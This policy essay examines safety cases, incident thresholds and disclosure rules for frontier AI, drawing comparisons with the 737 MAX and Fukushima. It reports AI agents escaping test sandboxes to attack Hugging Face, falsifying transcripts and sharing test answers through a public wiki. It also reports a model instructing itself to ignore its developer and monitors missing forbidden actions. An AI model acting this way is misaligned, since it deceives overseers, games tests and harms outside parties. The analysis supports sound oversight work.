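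OpenAI has sometimes taken the burden of proof on itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, describes treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when the company was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached". OpenAI also treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may achieve with it. In August it paused training on its latest models, partly because of preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

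The next month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although no incident had occurred. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking users for permission. OpenAI could act on fairly modest evidence because nobody was using the model yet, and the company could still train later models from the same base.

Training is more contentious. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes Sean Heelan as saying that OpenAI assumes its reinforcement learning must go ahead and promises to minimize incidents. In Heelan's view, the public expects a guarantee that the training won't interfere with other people's systems, and if that guarantee is hard to give, the public expects the company to solve the problem or not train.

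thezvi would accept some interference if the damage stayed well within what OpenAI could pay and OpenAI did pay for it. This would correct the mistake of the developer that counts only its own losses. It would do nothing about damage too large for any company to pay for, and thezvi regards that as potentially a very different situation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

After a 2018 crash, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, calculated the risk and let the aircraft model keep flying. On 29 October a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air had crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software that relied on it had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual.

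In December the FAA estimated that, if nobody corrected the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already decided that the software needed to change, but it did not ground the aircraft. It relied on the new instructions while Boeing prepared a correction. A House committee made the estimate public a year later.

The estimate looks like an overwhelming reason to ground the fleet, but it covered several decades and thousands of aircraft, most of which Boeing had not yet built. Fifteen crashes over 45 years would be one every three years on average. Suppose the small early fleet carried a tenth of the average risk, and Boeing needed eight months to correct the software. The expected number of crashes in that time would be

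(1/3) × (1/10) × (8/12) ≈ 0.02

A regulator might accept a 2% chance of a crash to avoid grounding a new airliner around the world, although many passengers would not.

But the estimate depended on a side-claim that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly if the software malfunctioned. If crews failed one time in five instead of one in 100, the risk would be 20 times as high, and the expected number of crashes in eight months would be more than 0.4. The Lion Air pilots had not known that the software existed, so their failure was weak evidence about crews who did know. There was little other evidence about such crews, though, so the 2% estimate deserved much less confidence than the decision required.

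The FAA's instructions were already in force on 10 March 2019, about three months after the estimate, when the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. That evening the acting head of the FAA said that its review so far "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site had linked the two accidents. The regulators had much the same information on 12 March, but the FAA was waiting for evidence of a common cause before grounding the aircraft, while the others would have needed evidence against one to let it keep flying.

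### When a developer must revise its safety case

The decision to revise a safety case depends less on the consequences than the decision to stop the system does. A safety case with a false premise needs correcting even if the system poses no danger, because other people rely on the argument. It is hard to say how much doubt should oblige a developer to reopen the case.

The British Ministry of Defence sets a low bar for evidence against a safety case in Defence Standard 00-56, its standard for managing the safety of military systems. Guidance to the 2007 issue tells contractors to keep trying to refute the safety case throughout a system's life. It defines counter-evidence as anything with the potential to undermine an already accepted argument, and says contractors should search for it, record it, analyse it and act on it.

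Under this approach, a contractor must analyze any finding that could undermine the safety argument, even if no incident has occurred and the finding probably makes no difference. If OpenAI had followed such a standard in May 2026, the internet access that its staff noticed that month would have been counter-evidence to any claim that its test agents were isolated.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a higher bar. Measure 7.2 covers the developer's justification for accepting a model's risks, and Measure 7.6 covers when the developer must update its Model Report, the document that contains the justification. Under these measures, OpenAI says it records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold" and will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting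 the risks "has been materially undermined".

The duty to list those conditions comes closest, of all the rules discussed here, to what Popper asked for, a statement in advance of what would count against a claim. Its usefulness depends on the conditions developers choose. "A model in a test environment reaches the internet" is a useful condition because an incident can clearly meet it. "The risk landscape changes significantly" would let the developer decide afterwards whether the condition had been met. If the developer keeps the list confidential, only the developer and the regulator can compare it with events.

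The phrase "reasonable grounds" helps because it doesn't require proof that the risk has become unacceptable. "Materially" gives the developer more discretion. OpenAI gives a serious incident as one example of what could require an update, along with further training that changes a model's abilities and new uses that increase the risk. It first does a systemic risk assessment, then updates the report "as appropriate". A developer could therefore investigate an incident, conclude that it changed nothing material, and leave the report as it was.

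OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. These exceptions make sense for a routine review, but none of them should excuse a developer from an update that an incident has made necessary, because an incident can show that the original justification was wrong even if the model hasn't changed.

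For risks that come from a model getting around oversight, the framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but internal models only in some cases. It clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. It might also cover the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have to make that judgement.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

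Most of the law's definition concerns harm. It covers three harmful kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The agents injured nobody and caused far less harm than the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

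The definition's category for behaviour also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents in July were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive their developer. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, so one could argue that this category applied. The state could reply that the falsifications were small, or that they did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so Snow could not have taken them into account.

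California's legislators had considered a broader definition of an incident. A committee document from the California State Assembly lists changes that narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Under another change, developers would give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internal models instead of publishing them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally put more emphasis on behaviour. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, as incidents. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would have fitted that definition much more easily. New York has since amended the act to follow California's law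 more closely.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, but an annual audit could easily have missed an escape that went unnoticed for 11 days.

### Thresholds for harm and claims about behaviour

Developers' safety cases tend to contain claims about behaviour, such as "agents under test cannot reach the internet". If the law requires developers to report only harm, an incident can refute such a claim without anyone having to report it. Suppose one escape in 1,000 injures someone. A regulator that relies on injury reports will, on average, first learn of the problem after 1,000 escapes, each of which refuted the claim.

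A report of harm also may not refute any claim about an agent's behaviour. An agent might do exactly what a user authorised and injure someone because the user made a mistake. The state would receive a report, but the developer's claim that its agents stay within their instructions would still be true.

A regulator whose law defines incidents by harm therefore can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that developers' claims are true. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that developers aren't reporting incidents, and the state can't easily tell which.

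Thresholds for harm have advantages. Investigators can usually agree on whether someone died, and a small state office could not examine every attempt by an agent to open a forbidden file. A law could limit the number of reports by listing a few kinds of behaviour to report, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its permitted environment, and letting developers send monthly totals for minor cases, along with how much the system was used.

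OpenAI's own framework mixes the two approaches. It defines systemic risk mainly by the severity of the harm, with the same figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its loss-of-control category also includes a model evading its developer's controls. The July incident was plainly an example of this, even though it caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

### What GovAI recommends

On 18 September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published a policy brief on these gaps, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, government evaluators and independent researchers. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to share the lessons routinely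 with the rest of the industry.

Kara makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of establishing which agent did what.
5. Specify the data that developers must preserve.
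6. Encourage early and frank reports by piloting safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report.
7. Require developers to plan how they will correct failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Together, the recommendations on near misses and on training and testing would extend the rules to cover the 2026 incidents. They would also reduce the evidence needed to start an investigation, which is sensible because an investigation is a small burden compared with the failures it might prevent. Better attribution and preserved data would make it possible to trace an incident to a claim.

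A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to define its incidents narrowly. The proposed safe harbours would weaken that reason, but they would also reduce what the company pays when other people suffer the damage, and so make its own threshold for stopping a system less accurate. Protecting the report but not the conduct it describes would avoid much of this problem, if lawyers can separate the two.

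None of the seven recommendations specifies when a developer should stop a system. Requiring a plan to correct failures comes closest, but a developer could keep the system running while carrying out the plan, as the FAA allowed with the 737 MAX.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Two days before Kara's brief appeared, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its rules for telling the public about misbehaviour, along with reports of six cases. One of its reasons, quoted in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, is that such examples can "reveal weaknesses in safeguards, or challenge assumptions about model behaviour". In safety-case terms, OpenAI expects some of its reports to contain defeaters.

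Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide what to do with it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who wants to disclose an incident and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

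These deadlines would have made a considerable difference to the six cases. OpenAI discovered some of them on 25 May and published them on 16 September, 114 days later. But a disclosure deadline doesn't affect how long an incident goes unnoticed. In one case discovered in May, models had uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. Fried and Sabin date those uploads to October and January.

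The most important incidents may also have the loosest disclosure deadlines. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". OpenAI also said the reports did not cover every case it knew about. In one reported case, it found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of summaries the model wrote.

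A single report can refute an absolute claim, such as that agents always follow their instructions. In one case, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

How a company classifies an incident can affect whether it discloses it. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Business Times reports that OpenAI did not disclose this because it did not consider it a security incident and because it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. That resemblance is a reasonable ground for not writing another long report, but the incident should still be counted. If a safety case assumes that some behaviour is rare, a tenth example is stronger evidence against that assumption than the first.

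Each report under the new framework describes what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it plans to do. The framework sorts cases by how much investigation they need but does not state what would defeat a safety claim. OpenAI could partly fix this by naming in each report the claims that the behaviour contradicts or weakens. Readers could then see whether OpenAI had revised those claims.

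### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for the safety cases themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

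Several of the guidelines would help people apply a standard of evidence after an incident. Developers should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would address a problem METR found in July. An alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm. Developers should also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds".

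A blocking threshold is the nearest thing in the guidelines to a stated defeater. If a model recognises 30% of its tests and the threshold is 20%, its good behaviour in those tests no longer supports a claim about how it behaves elsewhere, and the run can't go ahead. Exceeding the threshold removes support for the claim but doesn't show that the model behaves badly. A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the measurements can set it at 35%, which would allow the run to go ahead.

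For most other claims, the guidelines describe procedures for senior leaders to approve a run, for staff to record dissent before it starts, and for escalating incidents as they become more serious and investigating their causes afterwards. A developer could follow all of these procedures and still have no agreement on which events would show its safety case to be wrong.

thezvi praises the guidelines but thinks an attempt should count as an incident even if something prevents it or the model gives up. Since a prevented attempt counts against a claim about the model's behaviour but not against a claim about the sandbox, developers would do best to record attempts and escapes separately.

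The table sets out what triggers each rule and which decision it affects.

| Rule | What triggers it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Standard 00-56 | Evidence that could undermine an accepted safety argument | Investigate, and revise if necessary |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks is materially undermined | Revise the Model Report |
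| California's SB 53 | Specified harm, or deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Report to the state |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | A case that an employee flags and the safety teams accept | Investigate if necessary, and publish |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A serious alert that staff can't show to be false | Pause the activity |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | A measurement beyond a blocking threshold, or an alert during the run | Block or pause training |

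### Developer, investigator or regulator

A developer can act fastest and knows the system best. In September, OpenAI had a person reviewing an alert within 18 minutes of an escape, and no outside body could have matched that. But a developer loses money when it stops the system, and it may have to admit that it approved something it shouldn't have.

OpenAI has tried to separate the people who want to proceed from those who judge the evidence. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It says these decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For training runs, the September guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. thezvi would also give a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so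 that the power to approve a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

All of these people belong to the organisation whose claims they are judging, and outsiders may not be able to check the measurements they use. In a November essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed basing capability thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company calculates its published perplexity values with its own internal code, and third parties can't verify them. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments might play.

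An outside investigator has less reason to protect the original decision, but usually depends on the developer for access. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Those failures matter for the decision to restart, because staff had already let a test continue after an alarm. METR could publish its findings but had no power to stop anything.

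A regulator can have that power, and can demand records that a company would prefer to keep private, but the evidence still needs to be specified in advance. California's officials lacked a legal definition that fitted the incident. The FAA had authority, technical staff and an alarming estimate, and still set the threshold for grounding aircraft too high.

Where no rule sets the standard of evidence, courts may have to. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had safeguards approved by a third party. thezvi thinks Uthmeier was conflating several things. A judge could order OpenAI to produce evidence, but Uthmeier's demand in a video, "Stop calling it safe", doesn't identify a claim for the evidence to test.

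The same people don't have to make every decision. Developers are well placed to order a pause because they can do it within minutes and a mistaken pause does fairly little harm. Deciding to restart is slower and gives the developer's own interests more influence, so there is a stronger case for requiring an outsider's approval, as aviation does. After the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing had to satisfy the regulator that the aircraft was safe before US airlines could fly it again, which took 20 months.

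## Repairing a claim and protecting it from refutation

Before US airlines could fly the 737 MAX again, Boeing rewrote its software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and pilots had to practise in a simulator. These changes gave Boeing new grounds for claiming that the aircraft was safe. An incident could refute the new claim by showing that one faulty sensor could still make the software push the nose down. Boeing could instead have kept the old software and argued that the aircraft was safe with properly trained pilots. After any later crash, it could have said that the pilots needed more training.

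An AI developer whose claim has failed has a similar choice. It can repair the claim by fixing the system, adding a safeguard or claiming less, and then test the result. Or it can shield the claim by changing how it describes the failure. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of an agent's forbidden actions. Staff plant 200 such actions and the monitor catches 180, or 90%. The developer might respond in any of these ways:

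| Response | New chance of being proved wrong |
|---|---|
| Improve the monitor and plant 200 different actions | The monitor could miss more than ten again. |
| Add a second monitor and claim that the two together catch 95% | Both monitors could miss the same actions. |
| Limit the claim to short tasks, stop the agent from doing long ones, and repeat the test | The monitor could also fail on short tasks. |
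| Decide that 12 of the 20 missed actions weren't really forbidden | None. The monitor has now caught 180 of 188, or 96%. |
| Lower the threshold to 90% | None. The monitor has already reached 90%. |

Lowering the threshold can be legitimate if the rest of the safety case still works at 90%. The developer has to show that it does, because a monitor that misses 10% of forbidden actions lets through twice as many as one that misses 5%.

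### Lakatos's test

In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good revisions of a scientific theory from bad ones. He thought scientists were right not to drop a promising theory at the first conflicting observation, since the fault may lie in another assumption. But in his view a good revision has to predict something new that could turn out to be false, and some of these predictions have to come true. He called a series of such revisions progressive, and a series in which each revision only explains away the latest failure degenerating.

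Proposing a planet beyond Uranus was a good revision to save Newton's theory, because astronomers could calculate where to point a telescope, and they found Neptune there. Proposing Vulcan was also reasonable, because they knew where to look for it. It would have become a bad revision if, after finding nothing, they had added that Vulcan was invisible.

Boeing's repair of the battery on another aircraft, the 787, passes the test. Boeing had estimated that the batteries would vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in 52,000 (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more cases in that time would have been about one in 74,000. Boeing redesigned the battery, enclosed it in a steel box, and then claimed that a failed battery could not endanger the aircraft. In January 2014 a battery cell failed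 on a 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the box contained the damage. This was a fairly easy case for the new design because the aircraft was parked, but the design could still have failed.

Lakatos wanted a revised theory to explain everything the old one did and more. Safety cases need a looser rule, because claiming less can be the honest response. The developer in the table limits its claim to short tasks, and this is a real repair because it also stops the agent from doing long ones. If customers kept using the agent for long tasks, narrowing the claim would not reduce the danger.

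He also thought that people could judge a series of revisions only in hindsight, since a theory in trouble may recover decades later. Physicists can wait that long, but a regulator that waits leaves people exposed to the system's risks in the meantime.

### How nuclear risk assessment survived Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Nuclear companies and regulators estimate the chance of such accidents by probabilistic risk assessment, which involves listing the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core and calculating how likely each one is. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) asks why these calculations kept their credibility after the disaster, and identifies four defences of them.

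The interpretive defence is that the assessment didn't fail. The American Nuclear Society wrote that the Fukushima accident "could actually be considered a 'success'", given the scale of a natural disaster that the original design had not considered. Downer replies that deciding how large a disaster to prepare for is part of the assessment. The earthquake was only the fourth largest in a century, and experts had warned of the danger.

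Others argued that the failure of one assessment has no bearing on the rest, which is the relevance defence. Some blamed an outdated reactor design, and others Japanese regulators. But American authorities had approved the same design, and 23 such reactors were still in use in the United States. Regulators had also periodically reassessed the design with newer methods and found it safe.

The compliance defence is that the calculations were sound but people broke the rules. The Japanese parliament's investigation called the Fukushima disaster man-made. Downer accepts that misconduct probably contributed, but people break rules in every organisation, so an assessment that assumes they won't is as mistaken as one that underestimates earthquakes.

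People who use the redemption defence admit that the assessment was wrong but say that experts have corrected it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that its assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and began to revise them. It then licensed two reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to make the changes its review might require, and its chairman voted against the decision. Downer's main objection to the defence is that correcting one mistake doesn't show that no others remain.

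All four defences can be true, as Downer acknowledges, but some are easier to refute than others. The relevance defence can be tested because it implies that other reactors will do better. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote that the design of Soviet RBMK reactors made an accident like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible". Three years later an RBMK reactor at Chernobyl exploded. The interpretive defence is almost impossible to refute, because any wave that overwhelms a plant's protections is larger than its designers planned for.

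Downer's categories have a similar weakness. Almost any explanation of an accident, true or false, will fit one of them, so fitting a category doesn't show that an explanation is an excuse. In a companion paper, Downer recommends tempering accusations of deception, because complicated technical claims can be ambiguous.

### Do reactor accidents contradict the predicted rates?

Raju counts eight accidents that damaged the core of a commercial reactor in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. The French manufacturer Areva had estimated the rate for its new EPR reactor at 7.08 per ten million reactor-years, or one per 1.4 million. If every reactor in the world had been that safe, the expected number of accidents over the same period would have been about 0.011.

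Raju begins by treating all accident rates as equally likely and updates by Bayes' theorem. After *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a very small claimed rate λ is approximately

(λ*T*)*ⁿ*⁺¹ / (*n* + 1)!

For the EPR figure this is 0.0108⁹ / 9!, or about five in a trillion trillion. Raju warns against treating such numbers as precise, but concludes that the record has falsified the industry's claims.

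One objection is that a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting them as one accident reduces the total to six and raises the probability to about three in a billion billion. Another objection is that reactors have become safer. Raju allows for this with a model in which safety improves steadily with experience, and the probability is still only about one in 100 billion, even with Fukushima counted as one accident.

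But the model assumes that safety has improved at most fifty-fold since the early reactors. The EPR figure is about 740 times lower than the historical average, so this limit almost rules out Areva's claim before the calculation starts. Raju acknowledges that the choice of limit affects the result. The calculation does show that existing reactors were far less safe than the EPR figure implies, but Areva's claim was about a new design.

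It would be fairer to compare the older reactors with predictions made for them. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a cautious prediction of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years for light-water reactors, the most common kind. It counts three to five such accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, depending on how one counts Fukushima. The prediction implies an average of 1.5 over that period. With that average, the Poisson formula gives about a 19% chance of three or more accidents and about a 2% chance of five or more. The record doesn't clearly contradict the prediction, particularly because the formula assumes independent accidents, which the Fukushima meltdowns were not.

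Downer cites a more optimistic figure that was common before 2011, one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of even three accidents would be about one in 2,000. So it is reasonable to say the record contradicts this figure, even without Raju's more extreme numbers.

The historical rate of nuclear meltdowns is uncertain. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) reports estimates ranging from one serious meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600. Rose and Sweeting (2016) put the rate of core-melt accidents at one per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. They relied on lists compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and an energy researcher, because the IAEA publishes no list of accidents.

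Raju suggests that one reason predictions come out too low is that they treat failures as independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) finds a related bias in the usual method, which assumes that a reactor's protections are as likely to be working when an emergency begins as at any other time.

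Some specialists reply that these numbers were never meant to be true accident rates. Raju quotes one defence, which calls them a "platform for technical exchanges" between regulators and industry. This defence protects the method from refutation by giving up the claim that it predicts accidents. It would be more convincing if companies and regulators didn't also use the figures to reassure the public.

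Raju also asks whether companies act as if they believe their figures. For the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India, officials gave a rate of one core-damage accident in ten million reactor-years. At that rate, insuring one reactor against even a $200 billion accident should cost about $20,000 a year. Suppliers who trusted the figure should have found the risk cheap to insure, yet suppliers to India's nuclear programme resisted accepting much smaller liabilities. They may have had other legal worries.

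### Looking for evidence that confirms the claim

People can shield a claim without meaning to. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises the use of safety cases in regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

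According to a colleague's account on a safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson also thinks that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the case instead of challenging the case. In the same thread, *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't have the same problem. A later message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both safety case regimes and aircraft certification. Aircraft certification compared more favourably before the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the approval work on the FAA's behalf. But if the people who approve aircraft have the same bias, abolishing safety cases wouldn't remove it.

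Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject some other criticisms for relying on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after finishing a system.

Defeater-based methods, which Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby defend, counter this bias by giving authors a reason to look for contrary evidence. But authors may still choose doubts they know they can answer. A case that has eliminated four of its five listed doubts scores 4/5 on Goodenough and colleagues' measure. If its authors then list and dismiss five trivial doubts, the score rises to 9/10, even though the doubt that matters remains. Asking outsiders to supply some of the doubts would help.

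### Misconfiguration as an explanation

Anthropic blamed the set-up for its models' attacks on real companies, an explanation that resembled Downer's compliance defence. The set-up was indeed misconfigured, but people will sometimes misconfigure tests, and a safety case has to allow for that. Unlike most of the people in Downer's examples, Anthropic tested its explanation and withdrew the part that failed.

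### The German wiki

AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, in the spring and early summer of 2026, Reuters reported in September. They used it as a message board to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). According to the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting there on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents created backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July, Willison writes.

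Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered the edits in late August. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity had stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. Satter wrote for Reuters on 5 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago", so it is unclear who at the company knew in June.

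According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI regarded the agents' use of the wiki as a familiar kind of misalignment, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, which had affected the security of OpenAI and others. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that OpenAI also said the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing misalignment. According to Techzine, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

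These reasons are partly convincing. The wiki accepted edits from the public, so posting there was very different from breaking into a company's servers. OpenAI also conceded that it needed to expand its disclosure practices, and published its new framework 11 days later. The framework passes Lakatos's test because it sets deadlines that OpenAI could visibly miss.

Whether or not the episode was a security incident, it contradicted an assumption that agents under test work separately, because the agents were sharing test answers through an outside wiki. In August, OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face as an outlier that depended partly on messages between agents. Readers would have found this less convincing if they had known that agents had exchanged thousands of messages on the wiki a few weeks earlier. OpenAI told Reuters that the two episodes were unrelated and that the wiki didn't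 belong in a report on Hugging Face. But the wiki was still evidence about how rare messaging between agents was.

The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* criticises OpenAI for publishing categories of risk while withholding specific incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that its Astra model sometimes tries to evade oversight. This general warning is useful, but outsiders can't count it or trace it to a claim as they can a dated incident.

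### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, although no incident had forced it to. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, because a pause that only changes which company is ahead might not make anyone safer. But it only addresses whether pausing would help, and provides no evidence that the safeguards are adequate. A safety case that relied on the old promise to pause would lose that support, even if there was a good reason to change the promise.

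The new commitment is also harder to break. Under the old one, Anthropic would have broken its word by continuing without adequate safeguards. Now critics would also have to show that it had a significant lead, and Anthropic can dispute what "significant" means. The new policy adds published risk reports and safety roadmaps, which let people check whether Anthropic reports its risks and plans, but not whether it would stop. Anthropic did at least announce the change instead of breaking the old promise and then reinterpreting it.

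### Making shielding harder

Developers could publish in advance which events would refute their claims. The EU Code requires them only to record such conditions. Suppose OpenAI had announced in April 2026 that any unauthorised exchange between agents under test would refute its claim that they work separately. The wiki would then have counted as a refutation, whether OpenAI called it a security incident or misalignment. If staff knew about the wiki by 22 June, as Von Arx and Byrd inferred, the company would have had to re-examine its argument 16 days before other agents reached the internet on 8 July. It might still have let the later test continue, as it did after the alarm on 27 June.

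A developer can also put a date and version number on every claim. Anthropic does this with its scaling policy, so anyone can see which promise applied in January and which in March. Without the dates, Anthropic could more easily have obscured the change. Safety cases that cite the policy also need to name the version, or they may keep relying on a promise that no longer applies.

A record of every narrowing of a claim would show a pattern that is hard to see from a single revision. After Chernobyl, Western experts excluded Soviet reactors from their assurances. In January 2011 the World Nuclear Association declared that even a severe meltdown with a breached containment could not cause a major radiological disaster "from any Western reactor design". After Fukushima, Raju reports, it conceded that this "did not apply to all" of them. Each exception was defensible, but a dated list would have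 shown that each one followed an accident. The association would then have had to explain why readers should expect the next version of the claim to last longer.

Outside review can uncover incidents that a company hasn't disclosed. Within hours of the first report on the wiki, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, used his own AI agent to find more sites with similar messages. Axios reports that a group he belongs to has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. According to Reuters, OpenAI did not directly answer when asked how many sites its agents had used. The Business Times reports that the company has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

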